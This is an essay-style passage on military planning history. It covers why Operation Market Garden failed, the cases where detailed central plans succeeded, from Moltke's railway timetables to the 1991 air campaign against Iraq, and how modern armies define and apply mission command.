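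The Allies had better evidence than the photographs. On 5 and 6 September they decrypted German orders sending the 9th and 10th SS Panzer Divisions, which formed II SS Panzer Corps, to rest and refit around Arnhem. Senior officers of 1st Airborne heard about this on 7 September, in a form that hid the source. Miles Dempsey, who commanded the British Second Army, was worried enough to propose crossing the Rhine further upstream, at Wesel. Montgomery refused, which MacDonald attributes to air force commanders, who feared the guns around the Ruhr. Ritchie adds that the British chiefs of staff preferred Arnhem because an advance there might cut off the German V-2 rocket sites on the Dutch coast. But Montgomery and Dempsey did agree to enlarge the airborne force from one division to three.

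The decrypts about the SS divisions that Ritchie cites date from at least four days before Eisenhower's decision. MacDonald wrote that the warning came too late to affect that decision, but he was writing before Britain made its codebreaking public. Montgomery's intelligence staff had the warning in time but doubted that the SS divisions could still fight.

Optimism spread in the last week before the operation. On 13 September a 1st Airborne summary allowed for 10,000 German troops north of Arnhem, perhaps amounting to one or two battered panzer divisions. The next day's summary described fighting units there as improbable because the Germans needed every man at the front. That same day, the Dutch resistance reported that the 9th SS Panzer Division was just north-east of the city. Eisenhower's chief of staff, Walter Bedell Smith, asked Montgomery for a second airborne division at Arnhem.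 Smith recalled that Montgomery "waved my objections airily aside".

The planners were roughly right about the two divisions' size. Each had shrunk to about the size of a reinforced regiment, and hardly any tanks were near Arnhem on the day of the landings. But the men were experienced and had armoured cars, half-tracks and plenty of ammunition, and before the Normandy invasion they had trained specifically to fight airborne troops. Montgomery later admitted he had been wrong to suppose the corps could not fight effectively. Brigadier Gerald Lathbury, whose brigade had to capture the Arnhem bridge, had heard the warning while preparing for Comet, but said after the war, "I certainly never considered it in my plan."

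### Nine days on one road

The landings on 17 September went well. *Invasion From the Sky*, the next chapter of the official history, records that 6,769 men of the 101st jumped in half an hour, with casualties below 2 per cent. Things began to go wrong at the village of Son, where two battalions spent two hours clearing houses, apparently because they assumed that a third, coming from the west, would already have the bridge. Both groups were within fifty yards of the bridge when the Germans blew it up.

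The division's commander, Maxwell Taylor, had sent a company to another bridge over the same canal, near Best, although his orders did not require it. The company lost its way in a wood and ran into German reinforcements. After dark, the few dozen men who went on found sentries on the bridge and came under fire.

XXX Corps, held up south of Eindhoven, did not reach Son until the evening of the 18th. Its engineers built a prefabricated Bailey bridge overnight, and its leading troops met the 82nd at Grave at 8.20 a.m. on the 19th, at least 33 hours late.

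The Germans still held the bridge at Nijmegen. The 82nd had been responsible for a ridge south-east of the town as well as the bridges. By nightfall on the 19th, four attempts to reach the southern end of the road bridge had failed. General James Gavin decided to attack the northern end too, by boat. He expected 33 canvas boats, but only 26 arrived, twenty minutes before the crossing. On the afternoon of the 20th his paratroopers paddled across 400 yards of fast water under fire, and only half the boats could go back for more men. The paratroopers fought their way to the bridge from the north while tanks attacked from the south, and the first tanks crossed at 7.10 that evening.

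Bad weather in England was one reason the tanks did not press on to Arnhem. The 82nd's glider infantry should have landed on the 19th, but the weather kept it in England until the 23rd. Gavin was so short of infantry that he put 450 glider pilots into the line and kept a British armoured group as his reserve, which left fewer tanks for the advance. The next British division took three days to cover 100 kilometres of crowded road. XXX Corps did not resume its drive north until late on the 21st.

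At Arnhem, Lieutenant Colonel John Frost reached the northern end of the road bridge on the first evening with about 700 men, roughly a battalion. The Germans stopped the rest of the division before it could reach him. On the second day, fog in England delayed the next landings by five hours. Brice (2024), a volunteer at the RAF Museum, quotes the RAF's historians, who judged in 1951 that during the delay the position on the ground deteriorated so far "that it could not be redeemed".

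Radio failures made matters worse. The 101st could not contact XXX Corps on the first night because the glider carrying its British signallers had not arrived. At Arnhem the 1st Airborne Division's radios were too weak, so its commander, General Roy Urquhart, went forward to find out what was happening, and the Germans cut him off from his headquarters until the 19th. Only fragments of his division's messages reached the south. On the 21st XXX Corps still believed that Frost held the Arnhem bridge, but German tanks had driven his men from the last houses beside it the previous afternoon, before the British tanks crossed at Nijmegen.

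A few kilometres north of Nijmegen the British column met two German battalions with eleven tanks and a strong line of anti-aircraft guns. The ground beside the road was too soft for the British tanks to go round them. On the 22nd the Germans cut the road behind the column near Veghel, and Horrocks had to send a brigade back to help reopen it. They cut it again on the 24th and kept it blocked until the 26th.

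The Polish brigade finally took off on the 21st, but fewer than half of its aircraft dropped their troops. The survivors of 1st Airborne withdrew across the Rhine on the night of the 25th. About 9,000 men had fought on the north bank, and 2,398 came back. The Germans captured most of the others.

### How the Germans put together a defence

General Kurt Chill's decision to stop his retreat two weeks before the landings is a good example of mission command. On 4 September he was retreating from France with the remnants of three divisions and had orders to assemble them in the Rhineland. He saw that the Germans had very few troops along the Albert Canal in Belgium, so he stayed there and set up collecting points for stragglers. By nightfall he had gathered sailors, airmen and military government troops, and this mixed force drove back the first British probes. Two days later he reported to the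 nearest corps commander and placed himself under his orders. The German regulations of 1906 called for this kind of initiative when an officer's orders no longer fitted the situation.

The Germans called such a force a *Kampfgruppe*, or battle group, and usually named it after its commander. After the landings Field Marshal Walter Model, the army group commander, divided the area into three sectors, roughly one for each Allied division, and his subordinates filled them with whatever troops they could find. Those sent against the 82nd included battalions of men with ear and stomach complaints. At Arnhem, General Hans von Tettau led training and regional defence battalions against the British from the west, while the SS divisions attacked from the other side. Ritchie says that many of these units suffered heavy casualties but were critical to the German victory.

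Much of the Germans' speed came from preparation. According to a later study that Ritchie quotes, commanders in the Netherlands and the neighbouring part of Germany had arranged "alert units" well in advance so that garrison and home defence troops could move at once against an airborne landing. The battalions of the SS corps were also alert units. Model expected an invasion from the sea, and his intelligence officer expected an airborne drop east of the Rhine. Both were wrong about the place, but the alert units were still useful because their task did not depend on a particular landing site. They support Eisenhower's remark about planning better than his own story about the maps of Alsace-Lorraine does.

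The Germans also had advantages, nearly all of which they would have had under detailed command as well. Model's headquarters happened to be about three kilometres from the British landing zones. A glider carrying a copy of the Allied orders crashed near another German headquarters, and General Kurt Student had the orders within two hours. German reinforcements and ammunition came by land, while the airborne troops depended on aircraft that bad weather often grounded. Trees and hedges hid the defenders, and a few guns could block the road. Most of the German tanks that fought at Arnhem arrived from Germany or other fronts after the landings.

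The Germans lost the bridge at Nijmegen partly because of detailed command. Model had forbidden his troops to destroy it because he wanted it for counterattacks. He relented only around midnight on 20 September, about five hours after British tanks had crossed. His chief of staff later explained that the local commander had no authority to blow it up himself. Gavin gave other reasons for the German failure to destroy the bridge, including the attack from both ends and Dutch resistance fighters who kept it under fire.

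Improvised groups also fought badly at times. Near Veghel, one German parachute regiment attacked on 23 September after two nights of marching, with a poorly disciplined battalion borrowed from another regiment. The attacking regiment took its tactical orders from one headquarters and its supplies from another, and its attack made no progress.

American troops improvised too. The boats at Nijmegen landed them in such confusion that one company commander ended up leading parts of several units. A platoon with orders to bypass an old fort captured it instead, because the guns there were firing on the crossing. A willingness to act without instructions therefore doesn't fully explain the Germans' success.

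### The arithmetic of chained steps

Suppose an advance has to make six crossings, each with a 90% chance of success, and one failure stops everything. If the crossings are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of another, their probabilities multiply:

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

So a plan made of six steps that each look safe succeeds only about half the time. Now give each crossing an alternative that works in seven out of ten cases when the first choice fails. The chance of getting across each obstacle rises to 1 − (0.1 × 0.3), or 97%, and the whole advance succeeds with a probability of

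0.97⁶ ≈ 0.83.

The road to Arnhem had eight crossings. If each had an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of all eight succeeding would be 43%. At 97% each, it would be 78%. For a 90% chance of success at all six crossings in a six-crossing plan, each would need a chance of more than 98%.

These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows Market Garden's actual chances. The crossings were also not independent, because surprise and weather affected all of them. If all six succeeded or failed together, the whole advance would have a 90% chance of success, so multiplying the separate chances can make a plan look worse than it is. But shared causes also make alternatives less valuable. A second bridge is little help if the alarm that led the Germans to destroy the first has also brought troops to guard the second.

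The multiplication also leaves out delay, because it counts each crossing only as won or lost. XXX Corps crossed seven of the eight waterways but was too late for the last. It was at least 33 hours behind schedule at Grave, and another 35 hours passed before the Allies took the Nijmegen bridge. Nearly another day passed before the drive on Arnhem resumed. Horrocks had hoped to reach Arnhem by the end of 20 September, but Frost's men lost their last houses by the bridge that afternoon, so an advance that only just met his target would still have come too late for them.

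### How far the plan was to blame

MacDonald thought Market Garden failed by a narrow margin. If he was right, better execution might have saved it. The battalions at Son could have gone straight for the bridge, and some of the soldiers at Arnhem could have fought harder. The New York Review of Books says that some men of 1st Airborne ran away, a claim that angered one of the division's former brigade commanders when John Keegan made it in 1994. But mistakes and frightened soldiers are normal in war, and a plan that can only work without them leaves no room for friction.

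Haste explains less of the failure than it seems to. The division commanders warned of the danger of landing in instalments, and Smith saw the danger at Arnhem. Another fortnight of planning would also have given the Germans more time to dig in. There was a case for gambling against an enemy who seemed beaten, and MacDonald quotes Field Marshal Haig's remark of August 1918 that risks which would have been criminal a month earlier had become a duty.

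The optimism did more damage, because it made a plan with so little slack seem acceptable. If the SS corps could not fight, it hardly mattered that the British would arrive at Arnhem in stages and far from the bridge. Ritchie attributes the British defeat there to the speed and scale of the German response and to Second Army's failure to relieve them. In an earlier book, also called *Arnhem* (2019), he re-examines the common view that the air forces were particularly to blame. The airmen's choices slowed the build-up, but Montgomery accepted those choices and turned down an extra division that might have made up for the delay.

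Market Garden is poor evidence against optimized plans because its planners did not look for the arrangement most likely to put a strong force on the Arnhem bridge. The airmen protected their crews and aircraft, while the ground commanders wanted speed. The official history calls the resulting choice of landing zones "compromise in its least attractive connotation".

The plan was not adaptive either. The Polish brigade and the glider infantry had fixed landing places and dates before the battle began, and they could not fly in at all in bad weather. Another division was waiting in Britain, but it would fly in only after troops had prepared landing strips north of Arnhem, so this reserve was available only if the operation was already succeeding. The plan worked better at Son, where the Germans destroyed the canal bridge. XXX Corps had brought bridging equipment in case this happened, and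 its engineers replaced the bridge in one night once they reached the canal.

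## When has detailed central planning succeeded?

Some armies, unlike the Allies at Arnhem, have fought entire opening battles largely as their staffs had planned. These battles are the strongest evidence against the saying that no plan survives contact with the enemy, although most of these armies did noticeably worse after they reached the end of the plan.

### Moltke's railway timetables

In 1850 Prussia mobilized against Austria without working out which regiment would board which train. Units lost their equipment, and battalions shuttled between stations and found no food when they arrived. Moltke, who became chief of staff seven years later, set up a railway section in the General Staff. By 1866 the section's head, Hermann von Wartensleben, and an official from the trade ministry controlled the lines leading to the front, and they reserved trains for particular battalions so that no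 unit arrived split up.

In his *Memorandum on a Possible War between Prussia and Austria*, dated 2 April 1866, Moltke treated the war largely as a question of railway capacity. Prussia had five lines to the Saxon and Bohemian borders and could assemble its army there in 25 days. Austria had one line into Bohemia and needed 45 days to assemble 200,000 men, or about 30 if Bavaria lent it another line. Moltke wrote that success depended on Prussia deciding before Vienna did.

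The Prussian king hesitated, and Austria began assembling its army about three weeks before Prussia did. Prussia still caught up because it had five railway lines to Austria's one. In 21 days, Prussian trains moved 197,000 men, 55,000 horses and 5,300 wagons to the border. The plan could therefore absorb more delay than Moltke had claimed.

The timetable covered only the journey by rail. The five lines ended at points spread along an arc of nearly 500 kilometres, so Moltke had to bring the armies together by marching them into Bohemia. Koehler, a German officer who wrote a staff college thesis on Moltke's campaigns, describes Moltke's method as considering every detail beforehand and staying flexible afterwards. But Koehler also found that Moltke came out of the war annoyed with commanders who had not understood his design. Moltke wanted the General Staff to command more directly, and subordinates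 to take the initiative only when something unforeseen happened in a fight.

The staff had hardly planned supply. Moltke took Wartensleben with him into the field, which left nobody in Berlin to direct the trains. Contractors kept sending food that nobody unloaded, and 18,000 tons of it spoiled near the border while some soldiers fought at Königgrätz without having eaten.

The staff practised assembling the army for the next war. The first exercise, in 1867, took 32 days, and by 1870 the staff had cut this to 20. When war came, 380,000 men were ready to cross the French border after 19 days. But the exercises had never included supplies, and the supply columns travelled on the last trains. When commanders complained that their men had no food, Moltke refused to change the timetable.

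The French harvest fed the invaders in August, and they used little ammunition because they won quickly near the border. Then they had to besiege Paris. Moltke ordered up his heavy guns in September, but no working railway reached the city until late November, and the bombardment began only on 5 January. The First Army had started with 2,000 wagons and had only twenty left by mid-October.

### Vimy Ridge and Messines

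By 1917 the western front suited another kind of timetable, because the trenches hardly moved and an attacker could photograph them for months. In April the Canadian Corps, under British command, attacked Vimy Ridge in northern France. Its plan set four successive lines of objectives and a time for the infantry to reach each one.

The attack depended on a creeping barrage, shellfire that landed just ahead of the infantry and moved forward about 100 yards every three minutes. The shells kept German machine-gunners in their dugouts until the Canadians had almost reached them. This worked only if the gunners and the infantry both kept to the timetable. If a company fell six minutes behind, the shells would land 200 yards too far ahead of it, and the defenders would have time to come up and man their guns.

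The infantry rehearsed for weeks on ground where engineers had marked out the German trenches with tape. Sergeants and corporals, as well as officers, received maps so that they could take over when the officers fell. The gunners used sound, muzzle flashes and air photographs to locate more than four fifths of the German guns, which they shelled as the attack began. The plan left platoons to deal with any machine guns that survived. Under a new British manual, each platoon had its own light machine gun, rifle grenades and bombs for this purpose.

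Three of the four divisions took their objectives on the first day, 9 April. The fourth ran into a stretch of German trench that the gunners had spared at the request of one of the attacking battalion commanders. That evening an inexperienced battalion attacked part of the highest hill without a barrage and captured it. The Canadians held the whole ridge by 12 April, after suffering about 10,600 casualties. They also benefited from a mistake by the German army commander, who had kept his reserves too far back to counterattack in time.

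The plan went no further than the ridge. The Germans withdrew a few kilometres to a new line, and the attackers could not quickly bring their guns forward over ground they had churned up.

Much the same happened at Messines in Belgium on 7 June. The British had been tunnelling for up to two years and began by exploding nineteen mines under the German line. The infantry took the ridge that morning. Many of their losses came later, when too many men crowded onto the crest under German shellfire. The next large attack in the area began more than seven weeks later, and the Germans used the time to strengthen their defences.

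### The Normandy landings

The Allies landed about 156,000 men in Normandy by sea and air on 6 June 1944. The last things loaded onto a ship are the first to come off, so the planners had to know which units would fight first before they could decide the order of loading. They could not easily change that order once the ships were full. They timed the landings for when the tide was low enough to expose the beach obstacles, which gave engineers about half an hour to clear lanes before the water covered the obstacles again. The main thing left open was the date, and Eisenhower postponed the invasion by a day because of bad weather.

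At Omaha, one of the two American beaches, very little went according to the timetable. In cloud, the bombers released late to avoid hitting the boats, so their bombs fell inland. One tank battalion launched 29 amphibious tanks, and 27 sank. Currents carried landing craft away from their sectors. The defenders included troops from a full-strength German division that the planners had thought was further inland. The survivors of the first wave took cover behind a bank of stones as the tide rose.

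The Americans planned to leave the beach through a few small valleys, which the Germans had fortified. Small groups climbed the bluffs between the valleys instead, led by whoever was willing to go. Destroyer captains brought their ships in so close that they risked running aground, and fired at any German position they could see. By nightfall the Americans held a shallow strip of ground and had lost more than 2,000 men.

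Improvisation saved the landing at Omaha, but the improvisers used destroyers and reinforcements that the plan had put there. The invasion could also have survived a failure at one beach more easily than the advance to Arnhem could survive the loss of a bridge. Suppose five landings each have an independent 90% chance of success. If all five must succeed, the chance is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If any four are enough, it is

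0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 0.92.

This makes the real plan look slightly better than it was, because losing Omaha would have left a wide gap between the Americans at Utah Beach and the British.

The planners' forecasts were poor for the period after the first day. Caen was an objective for 6 June, but British and Canadian troops did not enter it until 9 July. The planners had given little thought to fighting among the thick hedgerows behind the beaches, where the Americans advanced slowly for weeks. In June a storm wrecked the American artificial harbour, so crews unloaded ships directly onto the beaches and landed more than the planners had thought possible. The plan called for the armies to reach the Seine after 90 days. They were far behind schedule after seven weeks, but then broke out and reached the river about two weeks early.

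### Soviet command and Operation Bagration

The Red Army prescribed methods in detail for its lower units and left larger choices to senior commanders. In *Befehlstaktik and the Red Army Experience*, Eisel (1992) used the German term, meaning "control by detailed order", for the control of lower units. Vladimir Triandafillov, one of the system's designers, saw that Soviet soldiers were only beginning to master modern machinery. He proposed that tactical commanders choose from set formations and follow norms, which were standard figures for things such as guns per kilometre. He scorned the older Russian reliance on a commander's talent and intuition, which he blamed for defeats in the First World War.

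Eisel's figures also show that Soviet battalions had little room for initiative. The Red Army had about one battalion per kilometre of front in 1941 and six to eight by 1944–45. That left each battalion an average of 125 to 170 metres, although many stood behind one another. In an attack on Romania in August 1944, between a quarter and a half of the Soviet troops were conscripts whom the army had rounded up in the countryside and given a uniform and a rifle, and it was easier to teach these men a drill than to teach them judgement.

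In Operation Bagration, the offensive in Belarus in June 1944, four Soviet fronts (army groups) attacked with more than 1.6 million men. The high command assigned the objectives, forces and approximate dates, while regiments had hour-by-hour instructions for artillery fire and assault formations. Troops rehearsed against copies of the German defences, and an elaborate deception persuaded the Germans to keep most of their tanks further south.

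Senior Soviet commanders had more freedom to adapt the plan than a company, which had almost no choice about how it attacked. Konstantin Rokossovsky, who led one of the fronts, wanted to split his main attack between two routes because the marshes left too little room on one. By his own account, Stalin twice sent him out of the room to reconsider, then gave way. Further north, staffs had prepared two routes for a tank army held in reserve. When the infantry made slow progress on the first, the commanders sent the tanks down the second.

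The Soviets took Minsk on 3 July and had advanced more than 500 kilometres by the end of August. They destroyed most of the German army group, which lost perhaps 400,000 men. Hitler contributed by declaring several towns "fortified places", which their garrisons could not leave without his permission. The offensive stopped near Warsaw, where the Soviets had outrun their supplies and German tanks counterattacked.

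The Red Army's losses were about 180,000 dead and missing and 590,000 wounded or sick. Nobody knows how many of these men would have survived if their officers had been allowed to bypass enemy positions such as machine guns. Eisel reports that the Soviets concluded from the war that small-unit leaders made no appreciable difference to the outcome of battles. He says that in Poland the following January, they had fifteen times the defender's strength at the point of attack. Their conclusion may be true with that advantage, but it is a poor argument for detailed planning in an army without it.

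### The crossing of the Suez Canal

In October 1973 Egypt attacked Israeli forces on the far bank of the Suez Canal. President Anwar Sadat knew that his army could not retake all of the Sinai, and he had dismissed a war minister who wanted to wait until it could. He aimed to inflict heavy losses, take some ground and restart diplomacy. These limited aims let the general staff plan the crossing and the few days after it in detail.

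The main obstacle was a bank of sand more than 20 metres high on the Israeli side. To make a gap seven metres wide for tanks, engineers had to remove 1,500 cubic metres of sand, which took sixty men with explosives and a bulldozer five or six hours. A young officer suggested washing the sand away, and the army found that five water pumps could do it in two or three hours. The time saved was important because the Egyptians expected an Israeli armoured brigade to reach them in about two hours. They planned seventy gaps and ten heavy bridges, and soldiers repeatedly practised their individual tasks on stretches of water inside Egypt.

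The Israelis had counted on 48 hours' warning and did not get it. According to the history website HistoryNet, they had fully manned less than half of their canal defences. The Jerusalem Post's *Yom Kippur the tide turns* blames contempt for the enemy, which led the army to leave one brigade facing five divisions. The Egyptians crossed at five places, supported by more than 2,000 guns and mortars, according to HistoryNet. In the south the water turned the bank to mud and the bridges were hours late, but the five divisions were across by the next morning. Egyptian studies had predicted 17,000 casualties in the crossing, and fewer than 300 men died on the first day. Infantry with anti-tank missiles then defeated an Israeli counterattack on 8 October.

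Sadat's directives called only for liberating land in stages, as the army became able to, and did not specify what should happen next. When Egypt's ally Syria got into trouble, Sadat ordered an advance towards the mountain passes to draw Israeli forces away. His chief of staff and both army commanders objected. On 14 October Egyptian tanks advanced beyond the cover of their anti-aircraft missiles, and the Israelis destroyed about 250 of them while losing a few dozen of their own. The following night the Israelis began their own crossing of the canal, and by the ceasefire they had surrounded one of the two Egyptian armies.

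In former CIA analyst Kenneth Pollack's account, Egypt's scripted crossing of the Suez Canal in 1973 worked because it required little improvisation from junior officers, who did badly when a moving battle called for it. His *The Influence of Arab Culture on Arab Military Effectiveness* (1996) concluded that patterns of behaviour derived from Arab culture were probably the main cause of weak Arab performance in battle, and gave weight also to economic underdevelopment and less to political interference. His later book *Armies of Sand*, quoted in Manara Magazine's *Book Review* (2024), lists the Egyptians of 1973 among the Arab armies that did notably better than others.

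The advance of 14 October is weak evidence for this explanation. The Egyptians had two days to prepare it, compared with many months for the crossing, and tanks without air cover would have suffered whoever commanded them. Egyptian infantry also fought stubbornly for two nights beside the Israeli crossing point, in a situation no plan had covered. Pollack found that Soviet influence did not contribute to Arab defeats, although the Soviets had trained and equipped the Egyptian army.

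### The air campaign against Iraq

The American-led coalition had five months before the 1991 air campaign to study Iraq's air defences and plan the first attacks. At 2:38 a.m. on 17 January, helicopters destroyed two radar sites near the border. Aircraft flew through the gap, and stealth aircraft began bombing Baghdad at about 3 a.m. Decoy drones then prompted Iraqi crews to switch on their radars, which revealed their positions to aircraft carrying radar-seeking missiles.

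The coalition issued this plan, and a new one every day afterwards, as an air tasking order several hundred pages long. Besides targets and timings, the order gave each group of aircraft a tanker to meet and radio frequencies to use. Without it, aircraft from several countries would have arrived at the same tankers together or crossed each other's routes. Pilots and their squadrons still worked out much of the route and the tactics. The order was too long for American aircraft carriers to receive electronically, so a plane had to deliver it.

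Iraq's air defences stopped working as a system within days, and the coalition lost 38 aircraft in combat in the whole war. The planners had scripted only the opening in full. After that they depended on damage reports that often came late, and each order took too long to prepare to be much use against mobile targets. Crews flew about 1,500 attacks against Iraq's Scud missiles and their supporting sites. The mobile launchers could drive away within minutes of firing, and a later US Air Force survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any of them.

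Planners controlled the ground attack closely too. Eisel, who helped plan it at corps headquarters, recalls orders that specified how many divisions and brigades should advance side by side and required them to keep contact with their neighbours to avoid shooting at each other. He also cites Robert Leonhard, another officer in the war, whose battalion and brigade commanders felt they had no tactical decisions to make. The secondary attack in Kuwait went so well that General Norman Schwarzkopf launched the main one about fifteen hours early, but this was still too late to trap much of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best force.

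### Testing the conditions

Superior numbers may explain some of these victories better than planning does. The attackers at Vimy, in Belarus, at the Suez Canal and in Kuwait all had far more men or machines than the defenders. But the Prussian army of 1866 was about the same size as the Austrian one, and its advantage came from a railway plan that got it to the border quickly. Armies with bad plans have also lost despite superior numbers, so the circumstances that made detailed planning work still need explaining.

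One condition for success is control over the resources the plan uses. Moltke's staff could decide which Prussian train ran at what time, but it could not schedule food deliveries in the same way once the trains reached the border, where there were too few roads, wagons and labourers. The comparison is imperfect, because the staff had also put much less work into supply. Even when planners had good control, they allowed for delays. According to the web page *Railroads Mobilization*, the German timetable of 1914 kept trains to 30 kilometres an hour on main lines so that the schedule could absorb them.

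The planners also need to know where the enemy is and what he has. The British had months to prepare their attack on the Somme on 1 July 1916, and the German trenches were as static as those at Vimy. But the British wrongly believed that a week of shelling had destroyed the barbed wire and dugouts. On much of the front, the barrage moved on as scheduled, the Germans came out of their dugouts with machine guns, and the British suffered more than 57,000 casualties in a day. At Vimy the attackers had better knowledge of the enemy, but they also had nearly three times as many heavy guns per yard of front as at the Somme. In 1991 the coalition had plenty of firepower but could not use it against Iraqi missile launchers it had not located.

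The successful plans covered a limited opening phase. A week after Vimy, the French general Robert Nivelle attacked on the river Aisne with a similar kind of artillery timetable, but he meant to break through the whole German position within two days. His infantry could not keep up with the barrage, and the attack gained a fraction of the ground he had promised. French soldiers mutinied in the following weeks. The Germans had captured copies of the plan, so its ambition was not the only reason it failed. Still, Nivelle needed his timetable to hold for many hours against an enemy who was reacting, rather than for one morning as the Canadians had at Vimy.

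Tight coupling makes a plan fragile but also makes detail necessary. Infantry behind a barrage or aircraft sharing a tanker must keep to a shared schedule, which good judgement cannot replace. A schedule adds little when units do not depend on each other in this way. Later in the 1991 campaign, planners assigned pilots squares of desert and let them search for Iraqi tanks there. Crews in different squares could not get in each other's way, so planners did not need to specify which tank to attack or when.

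Time to rehearse seems to matter least. In September 1950 American marines landed at Inchon in Korea after less than a month of planning and hardly any rehearsal, and they took the port quickly. The defenders were weak, and many of the marines' officers had experience of landings from the Second World War. The Canadians who raided the French port of Dieppe in August 1942 had rehearsed twice on the English coast, but about two thirds of the 5,000 men were killed, wounded or captured, largely because the planners had missed guns in the cliffs and provided too little fire to deal with them. The rehearsals had taught the men to carry out the plan but could not have revealed those guns.

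## What do armies prescribe today, and what do they do?

The American officers who felt in 1991 that they had no tactical decisions left to make served in an army that had officially encouraged initiative for nearly ten years. The army had become interested in the German method because NATO expected to fight a much larger Soviet force in Europe. Generals William DePuy and Donn Starry took as their model the German units that had fought outnumbered on the Eastern Front, according to War on the Rocks' *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025). Starry also studied the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, and his conclusions went into AirLand Battle, the doctrine of 1982. It combined strikes deep behind the Soviet front with quick, independent action by the units in contact with the enemy.

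The Eastern Front was an odd model for this purpose, since Sigg later found so little independent action among junior officers there. The Americans had relied partly on the memories of German veterans. Hermann Balck and Friedrich von Mellenthin, two former generals who met John Boyd in 1979, were explaining their own army's record when they named the German soldier's freedom to take the initiative as the key to his performance.

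For years the Army had no settled name for mission command. Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern (2026), in *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles*, found its parts scattered across manuals under labels such as "mission-oriented command and control". The 1993 edition of the main operations manual, FM 100-5, began to combine them. It defined the commander's intent as a concise expression of purpose and end state, much as the Army does today, and required every soldier to know the intent of the commanders two levels above.

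The term "mission command" entered the Army's doctrine in 2003. In 2012 the Army used it to replace "command and control", and it then covered a philosophy, a group of staff tasks and the system of people and equipment that supported them. An officer told that his brigade had a problem with mission command could not tell whether the problem was colonels' distrust of their captains or faulty computers. The Army separated the terms again in 2019, and *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019) presented the change as a lesson of the previous seven years.

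### The seven principles

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) defines mission command as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". Its seven principles are competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance.

Competence comes first because a commander cannot safely leave choices to people who do not know their jobs. Trust must be mutual, because a lieutenant will not use his judgement if he expects his captain to disown him when a reasonable decision turns out badly. Shared understanding means a common view of the situation and the intended result, though people may still disagree about how to achieve it. The commander writes the intent personally, and it is probably too long if it exceeds a brief paragraph. Disciplined initiative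 means acting within the intent, without new orders, when the old ones no longer fit the situation. Under the last principle, commanders accept the risk of letting subordinates decide, and reduce it by giving them enough troops, time and information.

Most of these principles make a subordinate less likely to misread what his superior wants. They do much less to stop one who understands it but prefers his own idea, as Steinmetz did in 1870. The word "disciplined" is meant to rule out such behaviour, but Steinmetz acted this way even though his orders forbade it.

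The manual is weaker on history. It dates the battle of Jena to 1809 instead of 1806 and calls the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 the "Franco-Russian War". Its more serious error is the claim that Auftragstaktik replaced detailed planning with delegation. The manual mentions Moltke's exception for mobilization a few lines earlier, but American officers who learn their history from this page could easily conclude that detailed plans are incompatible with giving subordinates freedom to act.

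### Britain, Germany and NATO

Britain took up mission command in the 1980s, for much the same reason as the Americans. General Nigel Bagnall commanded the British corps in West Germany and then NATO's Northern Army Group, where he argued for a mobile defence that would counterattack instead of holding a line. Such a defence needed subordinates who could act before new orders reached them. Bagnall became head of the army in 1985, and the army published its first formal statement of doctrine in 1989. British manuals have since described mission command as centralized intent with decentralized execution.

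When West Germany created the Bundeswehr in 1955, it wanted to keep the old freedom to choose how to carry out orders, but the founders had seen officers serve a criminal war both by acting independently and by obeying. They adopted a set of principles called *Innere Führung*, roughly "inner leadership", under which a soldier remains a citizen with rights and a conscience. The Soldiers Act of 1956 gave this legal force. A soldier may refuse an order that violates human dignity, and must refuse one that would involve committing a crime. The old regulations let an officer depart from an order that events had overtaken, but this law applies even when the order suits the situation.

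The German manual on leading land forces makes mission command the army's supreme principle of command. *Are OBL and Mission Command the same thing?* (Plischke, 2016) quotes or summarizes passages from the manual that base mission command on mutual trust and require superiors to tolerate their subordinates' mistakes, within limits. Plischke, a German officer, calls the method "a controlled loss of control". German regulations call it *Führen mit Auftrag*, "leading by mission", and do not contain the word *Auftragstaktik*.

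NATO has to make these national versions work together. Its 2022 capstone doctrine names mission command as a basic tenet, and the American manual of 2019 implements a separate NATO standardization agreement on the command of allied land forces. A common doctrine gives a Norwegian battalion and a German brigade the same vocabulary, but not the years of shared training that taught Prussian officers to predict each other's decisions.

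### When to tighten control

None of these armies tells commanders to delegate as much as possible in every situation. The American manual advises them to allow "the greatest freedom of action commensurate with the level of acceptable risk". It lists reasons for controlling subordinates more closely, including poor training, weak cohesion, little trust, legal or ethical ambiguity, and a need for several units to act together.

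The manual's examples match the conditions under which detailed plans have worked. Operations that need close synchronization "may require more detailed coordination, and be controlled in a more centralized manner". These include breaching obstacles, air assaults (in which helicopters carry infantry into battle) and "wet gap crossings" (the Army's term for crossing rivers and other water). A pursuit, by contrast, offers many chances for initiative, which commanders may waste by insisting on a schedule. The amount of control can also change within one operation. During an air assault, the flight and landing need precise timing because aircraft share routes and landing zones, but the plan for the infantry's actions on the ground needs less detail. Under the manual, even tightly controlled subordinates should act on their own when their orders stop making sense.

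The criteria for tightening control leave much to the commander's temperament. A nervous colonel can nearly always find that his captains lack training or have not yet earned his trust. If he then makes their decisions for them, they get no practice, and he will find the same reasons for control at the next exercise.

The German manual is briefer and ties the amount of freedom to the type of mission. In Norwegian joint doctrine, a force alternates between strict orders and decentralized freedom, and the doctrine warns that switching takes training and considerable trust. NATO's agility researchers had reached a similar conclusion from simulations.

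### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The seven principles of 2019 were still the American standard in late 2026, when Berntsen and colleagues used them in their study. (In August 2026, Roger McDermott, a specialist on the Russian military, gave the manual's title as *Command and Control*, which could mean a later edition or part of the 2019 subtitle.) Related changes to doctrine have mostly concerned drones and survival. The Army revised its capstone operations manual, FM 3-0, in March 2025 and added an instruction to "protect against constant observation", according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Army Rewrites Drone Doctrine Force-Wide as “Drone Dominance” Becomes Priority*. In May 2026, Stenson's *ADN 1-26 Evolving the Command Post to Employ C2 Nodes* introduced a doctrine note on replacing the traditional command post with command-and-control nodes.

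On 30 June 2026 the Army closed its Mission Command Center of Excellence, which it had founded in December 2010 and which worked on digital command systems as well as doctrine and leadership. Stenson (2026), in *Combined Arms Command inactivates Mission Command Center of Excellence*, explains the closure as part of a service-wide reorganization and reports that all the centre's staff and duties moved to its parent command. Most went to a new directorate, which also absorbed much of the Center for Army Lessons Learned, closed at about the same time. The closure alone does not show that the Army is giving up on mission command or wants its captains to have less freedom. Showing that would take a change in the manuals or in training.

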